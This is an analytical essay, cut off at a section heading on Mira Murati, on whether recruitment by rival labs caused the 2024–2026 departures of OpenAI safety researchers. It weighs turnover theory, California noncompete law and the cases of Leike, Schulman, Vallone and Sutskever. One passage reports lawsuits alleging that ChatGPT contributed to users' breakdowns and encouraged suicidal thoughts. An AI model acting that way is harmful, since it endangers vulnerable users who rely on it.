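# Recruitment by rival AI labs as a cause of OpenAI's safety departures

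## OpenAI's safety teams, the labs that compete for their staff, and how pull differs from push

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. It aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and to make sure that everyone benefits from it. Part of its staff has always worked on safety. Some do alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Others test new models for dangerous abilities, build safeguards into products, or advise on policy and on how ready the company and the world are for AGI. Since 2024 many of these people have left, and several of the best known have joined competitors.

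The most prominent safety group was the Superalignment team, which OpenAI formed in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike. *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024) describes the team's task as ensuring that humans keep control of machines far more capable than themselves. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said the team meant to solve the problem within four years, by mid-2027, with 20% of the computing power that OpenAI had secured by then. Both leaders announced their resignations within hours of each other in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team the same month.

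Gizmodo's list of later departures includes Miles Brundage, who led work on AGI readiness and left in October 2024, and Andrea Vallone, who led safety research on mental health and left a year later. OpenAI disbanded another group, Mission Alignment, in February 2026. Its former leader, Josh Achiam, became "chief futurist" and then resigned, days before news that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was also leaving. These people held different posts with different duties, although Gizmodo compares the job to drumming for Spinal Tap, the film band that cannot keep a drummer. A list of departures also doesn't show why people left.

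Four competitors matter most here. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021; it makes the Claude models and presents safety as its purpose. Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 to build a safe superintelligent AI and no other product. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 and staffed it partly with former colleagues. Meta set up its superintelligence unit in mid-2025 and became known for its large pay offers to researchers.

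Leike and OpenAI co-founder John Schulman both went to Anthropic, and Schulman later moved to Thinking Machines Lab. Testing whether rivals hired OpenAI's safety staff away, as such moves suggest, requires asking whether these people would have left when they did if no rival had wanted them. A list of moves can't answer that directly.

### Push, pull and the pulled departure

A push factor is something about the present employer that makes a person want to leave, such as a broken promise, a dissolved team or a manager they no longer trust. A pull factor is something another employer or project offers that makes a person want to go there, such as better colleagues, more money or a company of their own. Most departures involve both. A departure counts as pulled if it would not have happened when it did without the outside offer.

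Where someone went after leaving OpenAI is weak evidence of whether a rival lured them away. People who quit in disgust still need work, and specialists in aligning very large AI models can do that work at only a handful of companies, nearly all of them OpenAI's rivals. A move to Anthropic is therefore to be expected whether Anthropic lured the person away or the person decided to leave and then looked for a job. Scholars of job turnover separate leavers' destinations from their reasons for leaving on similar grounds. Hom, Mitchell and colleagues (2012), in *Reviewing Employee Turnover*, propose recording where leavers end up, but they classify leavers by whether they wanted to go and whether the choice was theirs.

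Counting departures by destination can give a much higher figure for pull than counting them by cause. Suppose that ten people leave a lab's safety team in one year and six of them join rival labs. Four of those six had already decided to quit and took a rival's job because it was the obvious next one. The other two would have stayed without an offer. Pull then accounts for 60% of departures by destination but only 20% by cause. The destination figure is a ceiling, since a rival can seldom have pulled away someone who did not go there (an offer that later fell through would be an exception), but the true figure could be anywhere below it.

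The words "when it did" in the definition also matter. If one of the four who had decided to quit had meant to wait another year, and a rival's offer brought the date forward, her departure would count as pulled and the share would rise to 30%. If the test were whether she would have left within five years without the offer, the share would fall back to 20%. Two people can agree on every fact about a departure and still disagree about whether recruitment caused it, because one is thinking about when the person left and the other about whether they would have left eventually.

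In mixed cases, a person leaves only because they are discontented and also have an offer. In the original example of ten leavers, Ana and Ben are the two who were pulled. Ana liked her job and left only because the other one was better. Ben had grown unhappy, but not enough to quit without another job lined up. If he had been happy, he would have turned the recruiter down. The other eight left out of discontent and would have gone anyway.

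| Leavers in the invented example | Would have stayed without an offer | Would have stayed without the discontent |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | No |
| Ben | Yes | Yes |
| The other eight | No | Yes |
| Share of departures credited | 20% to pull | 90% to push |

The shares add up to 110% because Ben counts in both columns. One column counts people who would have stayed without a rival's offer, and the other counts people who would have stayed without their grievances at OpenAI. Either change would have kept Ben. The sum can also fall below 100%. Someone angry enough to quit without an offer, whose offer was also good enough to tempt a contented employee, would have left if only one of the two had been removed, and so counts in neither column. A claim like "40% pull, 60% push" therefore assumes that departures divide between the two causes, which they may not.

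Ben is probably not unusual. In *Pushed, Pulled, and Jolted*, a 2026 essay on why people resign, the organisational psychologist Anthony Klotz writes that push and pull "work in tandem". He says very contented people may ignore even a highly attractive alternative, while very unhappy people with nowhere to go may feel little urge to leave. He adds that this picture is incomplete, since people without alternatives often quit, and so do people who love their jobs.

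### What research on job turnover adds

For much of the twentieth century, researchers explained quitting by how much people disliked their jobs and how easily they could find others. The explanation was sensible and predicted rather badly. Terence Mitchell, a management professor, said in University of Washington Magazine's *2 UW professors changed the way we look at workplace turnover* that the statistical relationships between satisfaction and leaving "were awful". In 1994 he and Thomas Lee proposed what they called the unfolding model. In it most resignations begin with a "shock", an event, good or bad, that jars someone into thinking about leaving. Lee and Mitchell describe four paths out of a job:

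- An event triggers a plan that the person already had, as when a graduate school admits them.
- Something happens that offends the person's values or goals, such as a boss's pressure to break the law, and they go, often with no new job in view.
- An unsolicited offer, or even a feeler from another employer, leads the person to compare jobs.
- Dissatisfaction builds up slowly, with no shock at all.

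Unsolicited job offers are common. Holtom and Inderrieden (2006), in *Integrating the Unfolding Model and Job Embeddedness Model*, cite a 2005 study in which a shock, rather than accumulated dissatisfaction, immediately preceded more than 60% of resignations across several industries. The most frequent shock was an unsolicited job offer. Klotz reports a study of around 200 people who had left accounting firms, in which about 40% of the shocks were outside opportunities, slightly more were events at work, and the rest came from private life. Mueller (2017), in *Job Search Behavior among the Employed and Non‐Employed*, found that employed people who said they were not actively looking for work received over a quarter of all the job offers in the sample.

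*Understanding Voluntary Turnover* (Lee, Gerhart, Weller and Trevor, 2008) comes closest to addressing how satisfied people were with their jobs before they left for unsolicited offers. It used a large national sample and modelled resignations separately by reason. Unsolicited offers and family reasons together accounted for 40% of resignations, so the share for offers alone is smaller. Job satisfaction made less difference to whether people resigned for these reasons than for others.

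This means that satisfied and dissatisfied employees differed less in how readily they left through unsolicited offers. The dissatisfied may still have left that way more often, so the finding doesn't show that people who took such offers had been happy. In a later paper, *Distinct turnover paths and differential effect of job satisfaction*, Tae Heon Lee goes a little further, writing that people who leave for a better alternative are often not dissatisfied. But Lee is describing what the unfolding model implies, not reporting a measurement.

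His earlier doctoral work, *Distinct Voluntary Turnover Paths and Determinants* (Lee, 2004), shows how such a study can separate cause from destination. Lee used a long-running American survey that began following a group of young people in 1979. He sorted those who resigned into five groups by their reason for leaving: to take another job, to look for a job, to accept an unsolicited offer, for family reasons, or for other reasons. He then used survival analysis, which estimates how the chance of an event changes over time, and treated the five reasons as competing ways for a job to end. This allowed factors such as satisfaction and pay to carry a different weight for each reason, and the five groups proved statistically distinct. A table of destinations would not distinguish people who quit to take another job from those who accepted an unsolicited offer, because both groups end up at a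 new employer.

These results may not fully apply to AI labs, because much of the early evidence came from nurses and accountants. Unsolicited offers may matter more at OpenAI than in an average workplace. Hom, Lee and colleagues note in *One Hundred Years of Employee Turnover Theory and Research* that studies of poaching suggest it causes more exits than scholars had presumed, especially in high-tech and professional services. Holtom and Inderrieden argue that people who fit their workplace well tend to resist offers, because they can expect only an average fit elsewhere. Good fit is presumably less of a barrier when the recruiter is a former colleague who works on the same problem and knows exactly what the person cares about.

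Departures also affect one another. Hom and colleagues describe a "snowball effect", in which people who hold similar positions in a workplace's communication network quit in clusters. If a rival recruits a team's leader and three of the team then resign, one offer has led to four departures. The other three count as pulled only if "the outside offer" in the definition can be one made to someone else. Requiring each person to have had their own offer makes the definition easier to apply, but it will understate recruitment's effect on a close-knit team.

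The turnover research mostly records what started people thinking about leaving, rather than what they would have done otherwise, which limits what it can show about the OpenAI departures. An offer may be recorded as the shock behind a resignation when the person would have quit after the next bad week at work anyway. The role of an offer can also be understated. Thomas Lee, in the University of Washington Magazine, uses the term "relative dissatisfaction" for cases where people may not realise they are unhappy until an approach from another employer makes them take stock. Asked later why they left, they may sincerely cite the old employer's faults, even though they would have stayed without the approach. Hom and colleagues also warn that faulty memory and self-serving bias can distort leavers' accounts of their resignations.

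### Why changing labs is easy in California

In many places, an employer can delay a move to a rival with a non-compete clause, a contractual promise not to work for a competitor for some period after leaving. California, where OpenAI and the four competitors above have major offices, does not allow this. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code, reproduced in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), voids any contract to the extent that it stops someone from practising a lawful profession, trade or business, and directs courts to read the rule broadly.

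California tightened its ban on noncompete clauses at the start of 2024, a few months before the Superalignment team broke up. Void clauses are now unenforceable regardless of where and when the employee signed them, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 16600.5*. An employer that tries to enforce one commits a civil violation, and the worker can sue. Devitt, Costello and O'Donnell (2024), in *California Doubles Down on its Noncompete Prohibition*, add that employers had to tell current and former staff about any void clauses in their contracts. SHRM, the association of human-resources professionals, lists an exception for people who sell a business and notes that some courts have upheld limits needed to protect trade secrets. A researcher cannot take OpenAI's confidential methods to Anthropic, but a standard contract cannot stop them from starting work there immediately.

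California's ban on non-compete agreements makes recruiting easier, which should increase the number of people who leave because a rival recruited them. It also increases the number who join a rival after deciding to quit for other reasons. Under a one-year non-compete, a safety researcher who left in anger might have spent the year at a university or a non-profit, and would have been listed as leaving the industry. In California, the same person with the same motive can be listed as a hire by a rival.

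## The case that Anthropic drew people with its work and colleagues

By 2024, an alignment researcher who was tired of OpenAI could do nearly the same job at Anthropic, in the same city and alongside former colleagues. Anthropic trained models of similar ability and presented safety as its reason for existing. Its leaders had come from OpenAI and seemed to want the safety work done. The argument for pull is that Anthropic not only took in people who had already quit but also attracted some who would otherwise have stayed at OpenAI.

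### Safety as a recruiting tool

Anthropic's reputation rests partly on how it began. According to The Decoder, its founders came from a group at OpenAI that objected to the company's more commercial focus after Microsoft became involved in 2019. They included Dario Amodei, who had headed safety at OpenAI but had also led its work on the early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, and his sister Daniela, who ran safety and policy there from May to December 2020. Safety may not fully explain the split, since the Wall Street Journal later traced the rivalry between the two companies as much to personal grudges and power struggles as to differences over AI, according to SmarterX's *The Personal Feud Driving the AI Industry's Future*. But a potential recruit in 2024 would mostly have heard the simpler version, in which people worried about safety left to start their own lab.

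Leike announced on 28 May 2024 that he had joined Anthropic. Two days later, *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (Lazzaro, 2024), an article in Fortune's newsletter, argued that a lab's position on safety was starting to matter in hiring. Until then, Lazzaro wrote, discussion of the contest for AI researchers had mostly been about money and chips. Experienced people could reportedly get pay packages of up to $10 million, and large companies could also promise them thousands of the chips that AI research needs. Leike, however, had gone to a rival "to do basically the same job". To Lazzaro, this suggested that a company's demonstrated commitment to safety could attract people too.

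She gave two reasons why it might. People who fear what AI could do have no time to waste at a company that won't take their work seriously. Engineers with no special interest in safety may also worry about their reputations, since the public could blame them for harm done by a reckless employer. Lazzaro thought Anthropic had gained most from this so far, and she listed work it could show a doubtful candidate. It had polled American adults on the principles an AI model should follow and trained a small model on the answers. It had just published research on the inner workings of language models. It had also set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can remove directors who stray from its mission, though Lazzaro conceded that nobody knew exactly how this would work in practice.

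Something must explain why a person moves between two similar jobs, but the argument doesn't show that it is the employers' attitudes to safety. Pay could also explain it, and none of the coverage of Leike's move reported what Anthropic paid him. Much of Lazzaro's evidence also concerns OpenAI's failings rather than Anthropic's merits: the compute that never reached the Superalignment team, the harsh exit agreements, and the former board member Helen Toner's statement that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes. Because a reputation for safety is relative, such failings made Anthropic's offer more attractive even if Anthropic itself did nothing.

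Lazzaro's article makes a good case that safety-minded people who leave OpenAI will prefer Anthropic, but finding out whether Anthropic's reputation led anyone to leave requires looking at the individual cases.

### Jan Leike

Quartz quoted Leike as saying he had joined OpenAI because he thought it "would be the best place in the world to do this research". He resigned on 14 May 2024. The next day Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, posted that four safety-focused staff had left in about a week: Sutskever, Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders (Fortune, 2024).

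On 17 May Leike wrote in a series of posts that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities, and that they had finally reached "a breaking point". *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported his best-known complaint, that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He wanted OpenAI to spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring and the effects on society. He said his own team had been "sailing against the wind", at times without enough computing power to do its research. He also called leaving one of the hardest things he had ever done.

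Four days later Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, supported the complaint about compute with accounts from about six people familiar with the Superalignment team. The team, about 25 people at the end, drew on OpenAI's ordinary compute budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. It could also ask for extra capacity between reviews, but senior managers routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati was among those involved in the decisions. One source said nobody had ever settled whether the promised 20% meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or very little until a large final instalment. All the sources agreed the team never received anything close to 20%.

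Kahn's sources disagreed about when the compute shortage started, which matters for explaining why Leike left when he did. Five said that access to compute worsened after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and a staff revolt brought him back. Sutskever had voted for the firing and never returned to work, so the team lost the one member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Another source said the shortage had been there from the beginning. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. *Jan Leike* (Booth, 2024), published in TIME, reports that Altman said in August 2024 that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety work across the whole company, a broader category than the work of Leike's former team.

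Leike announced on 28 May that he had joined Anthropic to "continue the superalignment mission". His new team would work on three subjects:

- Scalable oversight is the search for ways to help people give useful feedback to AI on tasks too complex for them to judge unaided.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation means using a weaker model to guide a stronger one, as a stand-in for humans supervising AI that is cleverer than they are. Leike's team at OpenAI had published experiments on this in December 2023.
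- Automated alignment research means getting AI systems to do some of the alignment research themselves.

Leike's work at Anthropic was much the same as at OpenAI, and Anthropic gave him people to do it with. Neowin, citing TechCrunch, said that he would report to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, and that the Anthropic employees already working on scalable oversight would report to him. Leike began recruiting for Anthropic in the announcement of his move, inviting applicants to contact him directly.

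One reading is that OpenAI drove Leike out, and Anthropic was a natural place for someone with his skills to go. The other is that he felt free to break with OpenAI because he knew he could continue the same research elsewhere, and that without Anthropic he would have kept putting up with OpenAI.

There is no public evidence of when he and Anthropic began talking. He announced his move only two weeks after resigning, which is quick for a senior post that comes with an existing staff, so talks may well have started before he resigned. But a company can hire quickly when it already knows a researcher's work. Even evidence of talks in April would not show whether Anthropic tempted him to leave or he had already decided to go and was looking for a job.

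Even if talks began only after 14 May, Anthropic could have influenced Leike's decision to leave before contacting him, because he could safely assume that it would want him. That assumption would have made quitting much easier, since he risked neither his research programme nor his access to very capable models. A test based only on actual offers would miss this effect, which may be the most important one Anthropic had on senior people.

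Anthropic's appeal does not easily explain Leike's departure, because the company had existed for about three years by then and he had stayed at OpenAI throughout. Anthropic had become more attractive by 2024. Quartz noted that Amazon had recently put $4 billion into the company, and that Anthropic claimed its Claude 3 models, released in March 2024, outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4. But the changes at OpenAI in the same months were more drastic and affected Leike directly. His co-leader, Sutskever, disappeared from the office, Leike's requests for compute kept failing, and he resigned within hours of Sutskever's formal exit. Sutskever's departure probably explains that timing better than an offer from Anthropic, which would have had to arrive at just the right moment.

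Leike probably would have left OpenAI at about the same time without an offer from Anthropic, though perhaps not if he had believed that no lab would let him continue his work. This fits what Booth wrote in a profile, that the move did not change Leike's mission and that for him it was "not about which company wins". The profile suggests that Leike cared more about the work than about which lab he did it at.

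### John Schulman

Schulman's resignation looked different. He had helped found OpenAI in 2015, soon after finishing his doctorate, and had never worked anywhere else. By 2024 he was head of alignment science and co-led post-training, the stage at which developers refine a newly trained model before putting it into products. After Leike left, OpenAI gave Schulman more safety work. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman joins rival LLM developer Anthropic* (2024) reports that he joined the company's new safety and security committee, and The Decoder's *John Schulman, OpenAI co-founder and key ChatGPT developer, leaves for Anthropic* reports that he had been due to take over Leike's position.

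On 5 August 2024 he published a note to colleagues saying that he was leaving for Anthropic. CRN's *OpenAI Co-Founder Jumps To AI Rival Anthropic To 'Gain New Perspectives'* quotes it at length. He wanted to concentrate more on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. At Anthropic he expected to gain new perspectives and work "alongside people deeply engaged with the topics I'm most interested in". He wrote that he was "not leaving due to lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI" and that the company's leaders had been very committed to investing in it. He described the decision as a personal one about how to spend the next phase of his career. Altman replied by calling him a brilliant researcher and a great friend.

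NBC Miami reported that Leike replied, "Very excited to be working together again!" The Verge reported in *Another OpenAI co-founder departs* that the two men would work closely together at Anthropic.

If Schulman's account is true, he is like Ana in the invented example of ten leavers, who was content where she was and left for something better. He announced his resignation and his new employer in the same note, so he evidently had the job before he made his exit public. His reasons concern what he would do next and with whom, and he explicitly denied the push factor that everyone had in mind after Leike's posts. Of the prominent safety departures from OpenAI to Anthropic, his looks the most like pull.

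The Wall Street Journal published some contrary evidence that autumn, drawing on current and former employees. According to Beebom's summary of the report, Schulman was disappointed that OpenAI had failed to bring Sutskever back, and frustrated by internal conflict and by the company's departure from its original mission. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had tried to persuade Sutskever to return. He suggested at one point that he would, but Brockman later told him that the company was withdrawing the offer.

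If that account is right, Schulman was not as content as his note implied. It doesn't follow that he would have left anyway. He could have been like Ben in the same example, unhappy but not enough to quit without another job. Schulman had stayed through Altman's firing and return, through Sutskever's exit and through the end of the Superalignment team. Nothing in the public record suggests that he meant to leave in August 2024 with nowhere to go. An offer from Anthropic therefore still seems to have been necessary for him to leave when he did, even on the Journal's version. (How far anyone should trust a warm farewell note is a separate problem.)

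He was already head of alignment science at OpenAI, yet he had to leave to concentrate on alignment. This may be partly because he was also running post-training and was in line to take over Leike's job, and both roles leave a researcher little time for experiments. Anthropic could offer him a job without those duties. OpenAI presumably could have too, if it had been willing to find someone else to do them.

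OpenAI would have had more difficulty matching Anthropic's colleagues. By August it had dissolved its most ambitious alignment team, and Leike, one of the people most deeply engaged with Schulman's favourite topics, was at Anthropic because he had fallen out with OpenAI's leaders. That quarrel was therefore part of the reason Anthropic appealed to Schulman. The two moves may be an example of the snowball effect that Hom and colleagues describe, although the mechanism changed. Leike was mainly pushed out of OpenAI, and his departure made it easier for Anthropic to pull Schulman away. Schulman still counts as pulled, but OpenAI could have done something about it.

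Schulman left Anthropic in early February 2025. Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup* that he had stayed just five months and was going to the company that became Thinking Machines Lab. Reuters' *John Schulman leaves AI startup Anthropic* (2025) quotes Kaplan as saying that Anthropic was sad to see him go but fully supported his decision "to pursue new opportunities". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman's brief stint at Anthropic comes to an end*, Schulman praised the "stimulating research environment and the kind and talented people" at Anthropic and said that he had chosen an "extremely compelling" alternative.

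His departure after five months, apparently without any complaint about Anthropic's work or his colleagues there, somewhat weakens the idea that he was especially drawn to them. If alignment research with Leike was his top priority in August, it no longer was by February.

His second move is much weaker evidence against the claim that Anthropic drew him away from OpenAI in August. People accept a job because of what they expect of it, so a job that turns out to be temporary can still have been the reason for leaving the previous one. The second move even suggests that he is quite responsive to offers, since it was the second time in six months that he had left a place he said he liked for an offer he said he liked more.

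The short stay also raises the possibility that Schulman would soon have left OpenAI anyway. Murati resigned from OpenAI in September 2024 and was hiring for her company within months. If Anthropic had never approached him, Schulman might have gone straight from OpenAI to her start-up in early 2025. Anthropic's offer would then have made him leave about half a year sooner. That still counts as a pulled departure, but it does little to explain why OpenAI lost him.

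His later decision to work for Murati also supports his denial. Kahn's sources had named her among the executives involved in refusing compute to the Superalignment team, and a man who had left OpenAI in anger over those refusals would have been unlikely to choose her as a boss.

### Andrea Vallone

Vallone led OpenAI's model policy team, which worked on how ChatGPT should respond to people in distress, including users who show signs of a mental health crisis or of emotional dependence on the chatbot. On 15 January 2026 she announced that she had joined Anthropic's alignment team. *An OpenAI safety research lead departed for Anthropic* (Field, 2026), published in The Verge, reported that she would work under Leike. She wrote that she looked forward to "alignment and fine-tuning to shape Claude's behavior in novel contexts", which is fairly close to her old work on shaping ChatGPT's behaviour,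 though with less emphasis on mental health. Sam Bowman, a leader of her new team, wrote that he was proud of how seriously Anthropic took the problem of deciding how an AI system should behave, which is the kind of appeal to safety-minded people that Lazzaro had described.

The same day, Brandom (2026), in TechCrunch's *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster*, cited Vallone's move as evidence that Anthropic "continues to pull alignment researchers away from OpenAI". But Vallone had told colleagues in October 2025 that she was leaving, about three months before anyone reported where she was going. WIRED's *A Research Leader Behind ChatGPT’s Mental Health Work Is Leaving OpenAI* first reported her departure in November, when OpenAI confirmed that she would leave at the end of the year and said that it was looking for a replacement.

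A long notice period like this is hard to interpret. Someone with a signed offer may agree to stay for a few months to hand over a team, and may keep the new employer's name quiet out of tact, but someone who has had enough may give the same notice and spend the time looking for work. Vallone did not answer WIRED's request for comment, and she gave no reason for leaving in the public statements that these reports quote.

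Conditions at OpenAI gave her possible reasons to leave. Several lawsuits alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to users' breakdowns or encouraged suicidal thoughts, and in August 2025 the company had reorganised a neighbouring group that worked on the same problem. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis* relays a New York Times report that in October, the month she gave notice, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users and set a goal of raising daily use by 5% by the end of the year. As head of model policy, she may have been troubled by this, but there is no evidence that it was why she left, and this kind of pressure can also make a researcher feel needed.

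Vallone's case is therefore weaker evidence than Schulman's that Anthropic drew people away from OpenAI. It shows that Anthropic could still attract a senior OpenAI safety researcher nearly two years after Leike arrived, and that he was still part of its appeal, but Vallone might have left OpenAI anyway.

### Whether a network from Anthropic's founding drew people over

A broader version of the argument begins before any of these moves. Anthropic's founders had friends at OpenAI from the start, who could tell them who was unhappy, vouch for candidates and privately give colleagues an honest description of Anthropic. If such a network drove the later departures, OpenAI's alignment researchers should have been among the first to follow the founders, and the people who moved later should have had ties to the founders.

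The early evidence on alignment researchers gives the theory little support. Hilton (2022), in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, disputes the belief that most of OpenAI's alignment staff had left for Anthropic. At the time of the split in late 2020, OpenAI's main alignment group was the seven-member Reflection team. By August 2022, four of the seven still worked at OpenAI and three had left, but none worked at Anthropic.

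Jacob Hilton worked at OpenAI when he wrote the post, and Altman and Murati reviewed a draft. In March 2026 he added a warning that many of its claims about OpenAI no longer held and that he had abandoned many of its opinions. But even readers who objected to how he used the count of seven accepted that it was literally true.

Commenters objected that Hilton's count left out most of the relevant people. One, who stressed that he might be wrong, replied that many employees who had come to OpenAI because they cared about safety worked in other roles, often as engineers, and strongly disagreed with its leaders. Dario Amodei took many researchers and engineers with him when he left. Others who cared about safety quit around the same time because they had lost hope of doing safety research at OpenAI without him, and only some of them went to Anthropic. Another commenter listed people who had moved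 but were missing from the count, including OpenAI's policy director and the engineer who had led the building of GPT-3. Hilton later edited the post to say that the figure did not give a complete picture of the split.

For example, the figure does not reflect what happened to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Hilton acknowledged in his own post that most of this research stopped at OpenAI after the split, but he did not count it as the Reflection team's kind of alignment work. Chris Olah had led the research before he became a co-founder of Anthropic. Several of his former team members stayed at OpenAI, but most of them no longer worked on the subject.

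Anthropic's founders drew many safety-minded people out of OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, though apparently not from the team whose main job was alignment. This is weaker evidence about departures from 2024 onward, when mostly different people left.

The theory only partly fits the people who moved later. Schulman had been at OpenAI since 2015 and knew Anthropic's founders from there. Leike joined OpenAI after the founders had left, and Vallone, who had spent three years at the company when she left, joined later still, so neither could have been following people they had worked with at OpenAI before the split. But AI safety is a small field, and people in it meet in other ways. For instance, Leike, Schulman and Amanda Askell, who had by then moved to Anthropic, co-wrote a well-known 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions.

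A more recent connection, with Leike, explains the moves better. Reports mention a personal link to him in both cases: he publicly welcomed Schulman, and he became Vallone's manager. He had been at Anthropic for only a couple of months when Schulman announced his move. If colleagues drew people to Anthropic after May 2024, Leike was probably a large part of the reason. Anthropic had been able to hire him because he had fallen out with OpenAI.

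## The case that new labs drew people with the chance to build their own

Anthropic could offer an OpenAI researcher a similar job at a company the researcher trusted more, but the researcher would still be carrying out someone else's plan. People who found a lab or join in its first months help decide what it works on and whom it hires, and they own part of it. OpenAI could in principle have met most complaints about safety by giving the safety teams more chips or holding back a product, but it could not have made an unhappy researcher the founder of a new company. Anyone who left mainly to run their own lab would therefore have left even if OpenAI had been well managed.

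Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that leading researchers care deeply about influence over what gets built and the freedom to follow their preferred technical approach, as well as about computing power and pay. Young labs can often devote most of their computing power to research because they have no customers, as Kahn and Goldman (2026) explain in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*. Established labs have far more computing power, but must divide it between open-ended research, training the next model and serving customers. A young lab's founding team also receives shares that could one day be worth billions.

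The chance to build a lab ought to appeal especially to safety staff. At OpenAI they had to win arguments with executives who had products to ship, whereas a founder can decide from the start not to make any. But few people get that chance, because investors do not give a billion dollars to an average member of a safety team. The argument therefore applies mostly to famous scientists and senior managers, and to the few colleagues they take with them.

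### Ilya Sutskever and Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever tried to replace OpenAI's chief executive before he left the company. In 2023 he sent members of the board a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Fortune (2026) reports that he confirmed writing the memo when he testified in Musk v. Altman in May 2026. Elon Musk, another OpenAI co-founder, alleged in that lawsuit that Altman and Brockman had broken commitments to him by pursuing a for-profit business. Sutskever told the court that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal". The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that those goals included safe AGI.

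Altman returned within days of his firing. Sutskever signed the letter calling for Altman's return and testified that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) notes in *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent* that Sutskever lost his board seat but remained an employee. But he never went back to work, and he resigned six months later.

Geoffrey Hinton, who worked with Sutskever on the image-recognition system AlexNet in 2012, told Bloomberg that the quarrel was between people interested in safety, like Sutskever, who wanted significant resources spent on it, and people interested in profits, like Altman, who did not (repeated in Fortune, 2024). Hinton was outside the company, but his account fits what Kahn's sources said about the computing power that the Superalignment team never got.

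Those are all reasons to leave OpenAI. The evidence that a new lab drew Sutskever away is what he did next and how he later explained it. He hinted at a new project as he left, according to the news site OODA Loop, and about five weeks later he announced Safe Superintelligence (SSI). His co-founders were Daniel Gross, who had led AI projects at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI. The company's founding statement, *Superintelligence is within reach*, promises "one goal and one product". Sutskever told Bloomberg that SSI would do nothing else until it had built a safe superintelligence.

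SSI thus promised to remove the pressure that Leike had complained about a month earlier, since a lab with no products to sell cannot put them ahead of safety. But in the same statement, SSI said it would advance its systems' abilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, so that it could "scale in peace". That plan would have done little to reassure an OpenAI employee who thought the whole field was moving too quickly.

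In a deposition in October 2025, a lawyer in the Musk case asked Sutskever why he had left. He said he had "a big new vision" that "felt more suitable for a new company". CTech, which reported the exchange, adds that he described SSI's purpose as "a new and different kind of research". He did not mention safety, Altman or computing power in his answer. Taken literally, it means he would have wanted to leave even if OpenAI had fixed everything Leike objected to.

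Sutskever's answer is hard to take quite that literally. He began it with "ultimately", which leaves room for other reasons. He also testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year before it happened, and someone who mainly wanted to start a new company would have had little need to replace the head of the old one. And if the Wall Street Journal's account of OpenAI's attempt to win him back is right, he could still imagine doing his work there in mid-2024.

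WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports that Sutskever's remaining stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion at the time of the trial. That gave him a reason to play down any grievance against the company, but he still criticised Altman in the same case.

### Whether a lab can recruit its own founder

SSI did not publicly exist when Sutskever resigned, so it could not have approached him as Anthropic may have approached Leike. But Gross could have proposed the company to him that spring, which would count as an outside offer. If Sutskever instead had the idea himself and took it to Gross, nobody recruited him, although the project may still have drawn him away. No public evidence shows which of them raised the idea.

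Investors came closest to making Sutskever an offer. According to *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 智东西, SSI raised $1 billion at a $5 billion valuation in September 2024, three months after its launch. It had no product or revenue. Given his reputation, Sutskever could have guessed before he resigned that he would be able to raise such money, and that expectation may have made it easier to leave. Anthropic's likely interest may have done the same for Leike.

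If every AI company had promised in early 2024 not to hire OpenAI's staff, Leike and Schulman would have had to reconsider their plans, but Sutskever could still have founded SSI. His departure can therefore be evidence that new projects attract people without being evidence that a rival lab recruited him.

Sutskever's case is fairly weak evidence even of attraction. OpenAI had more or less lost him in November 2023, and he would probably have left during 2024 even without a company to start. The new vision does more to explain why he founded a lab instead of joining one than why he left, though it may explain why he resigned in May and not a few months later. Joining Anthropic seems not to have appealed to him. He testified that on the weekend after Altman's firing, its leaders and OpenAI's board discussed merging the two companies, and that he had been very unhappy about the idea.

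Moving to a start-up gave him the right to decide what its computers were for. Computing power itself could not have been the attraction, because in June 2024 SSI had no announced funding and OpenAI had some of the largest computers in the industry. "If there's no funding, there is no big computer," he told the court when explaining why OpenAI had needed investors.

SSI has since raised a lot of money but hired few people. 智东西 cites figures from PitchBook, a financial data company, showing that SSI had raised $7 billion before a July 2026 deal with the chip maker Nvidia, which press reports valued at a further $5 billion. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in August that SSI had hired just over 50 people, in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. Those hires were spread over two years and every kind of technical job, so they cannot account for many departures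 from OpenAI's safety teams. Levy was the only other founder to come from OpenAI.

### Mira Murati and Thinking Machines Lab

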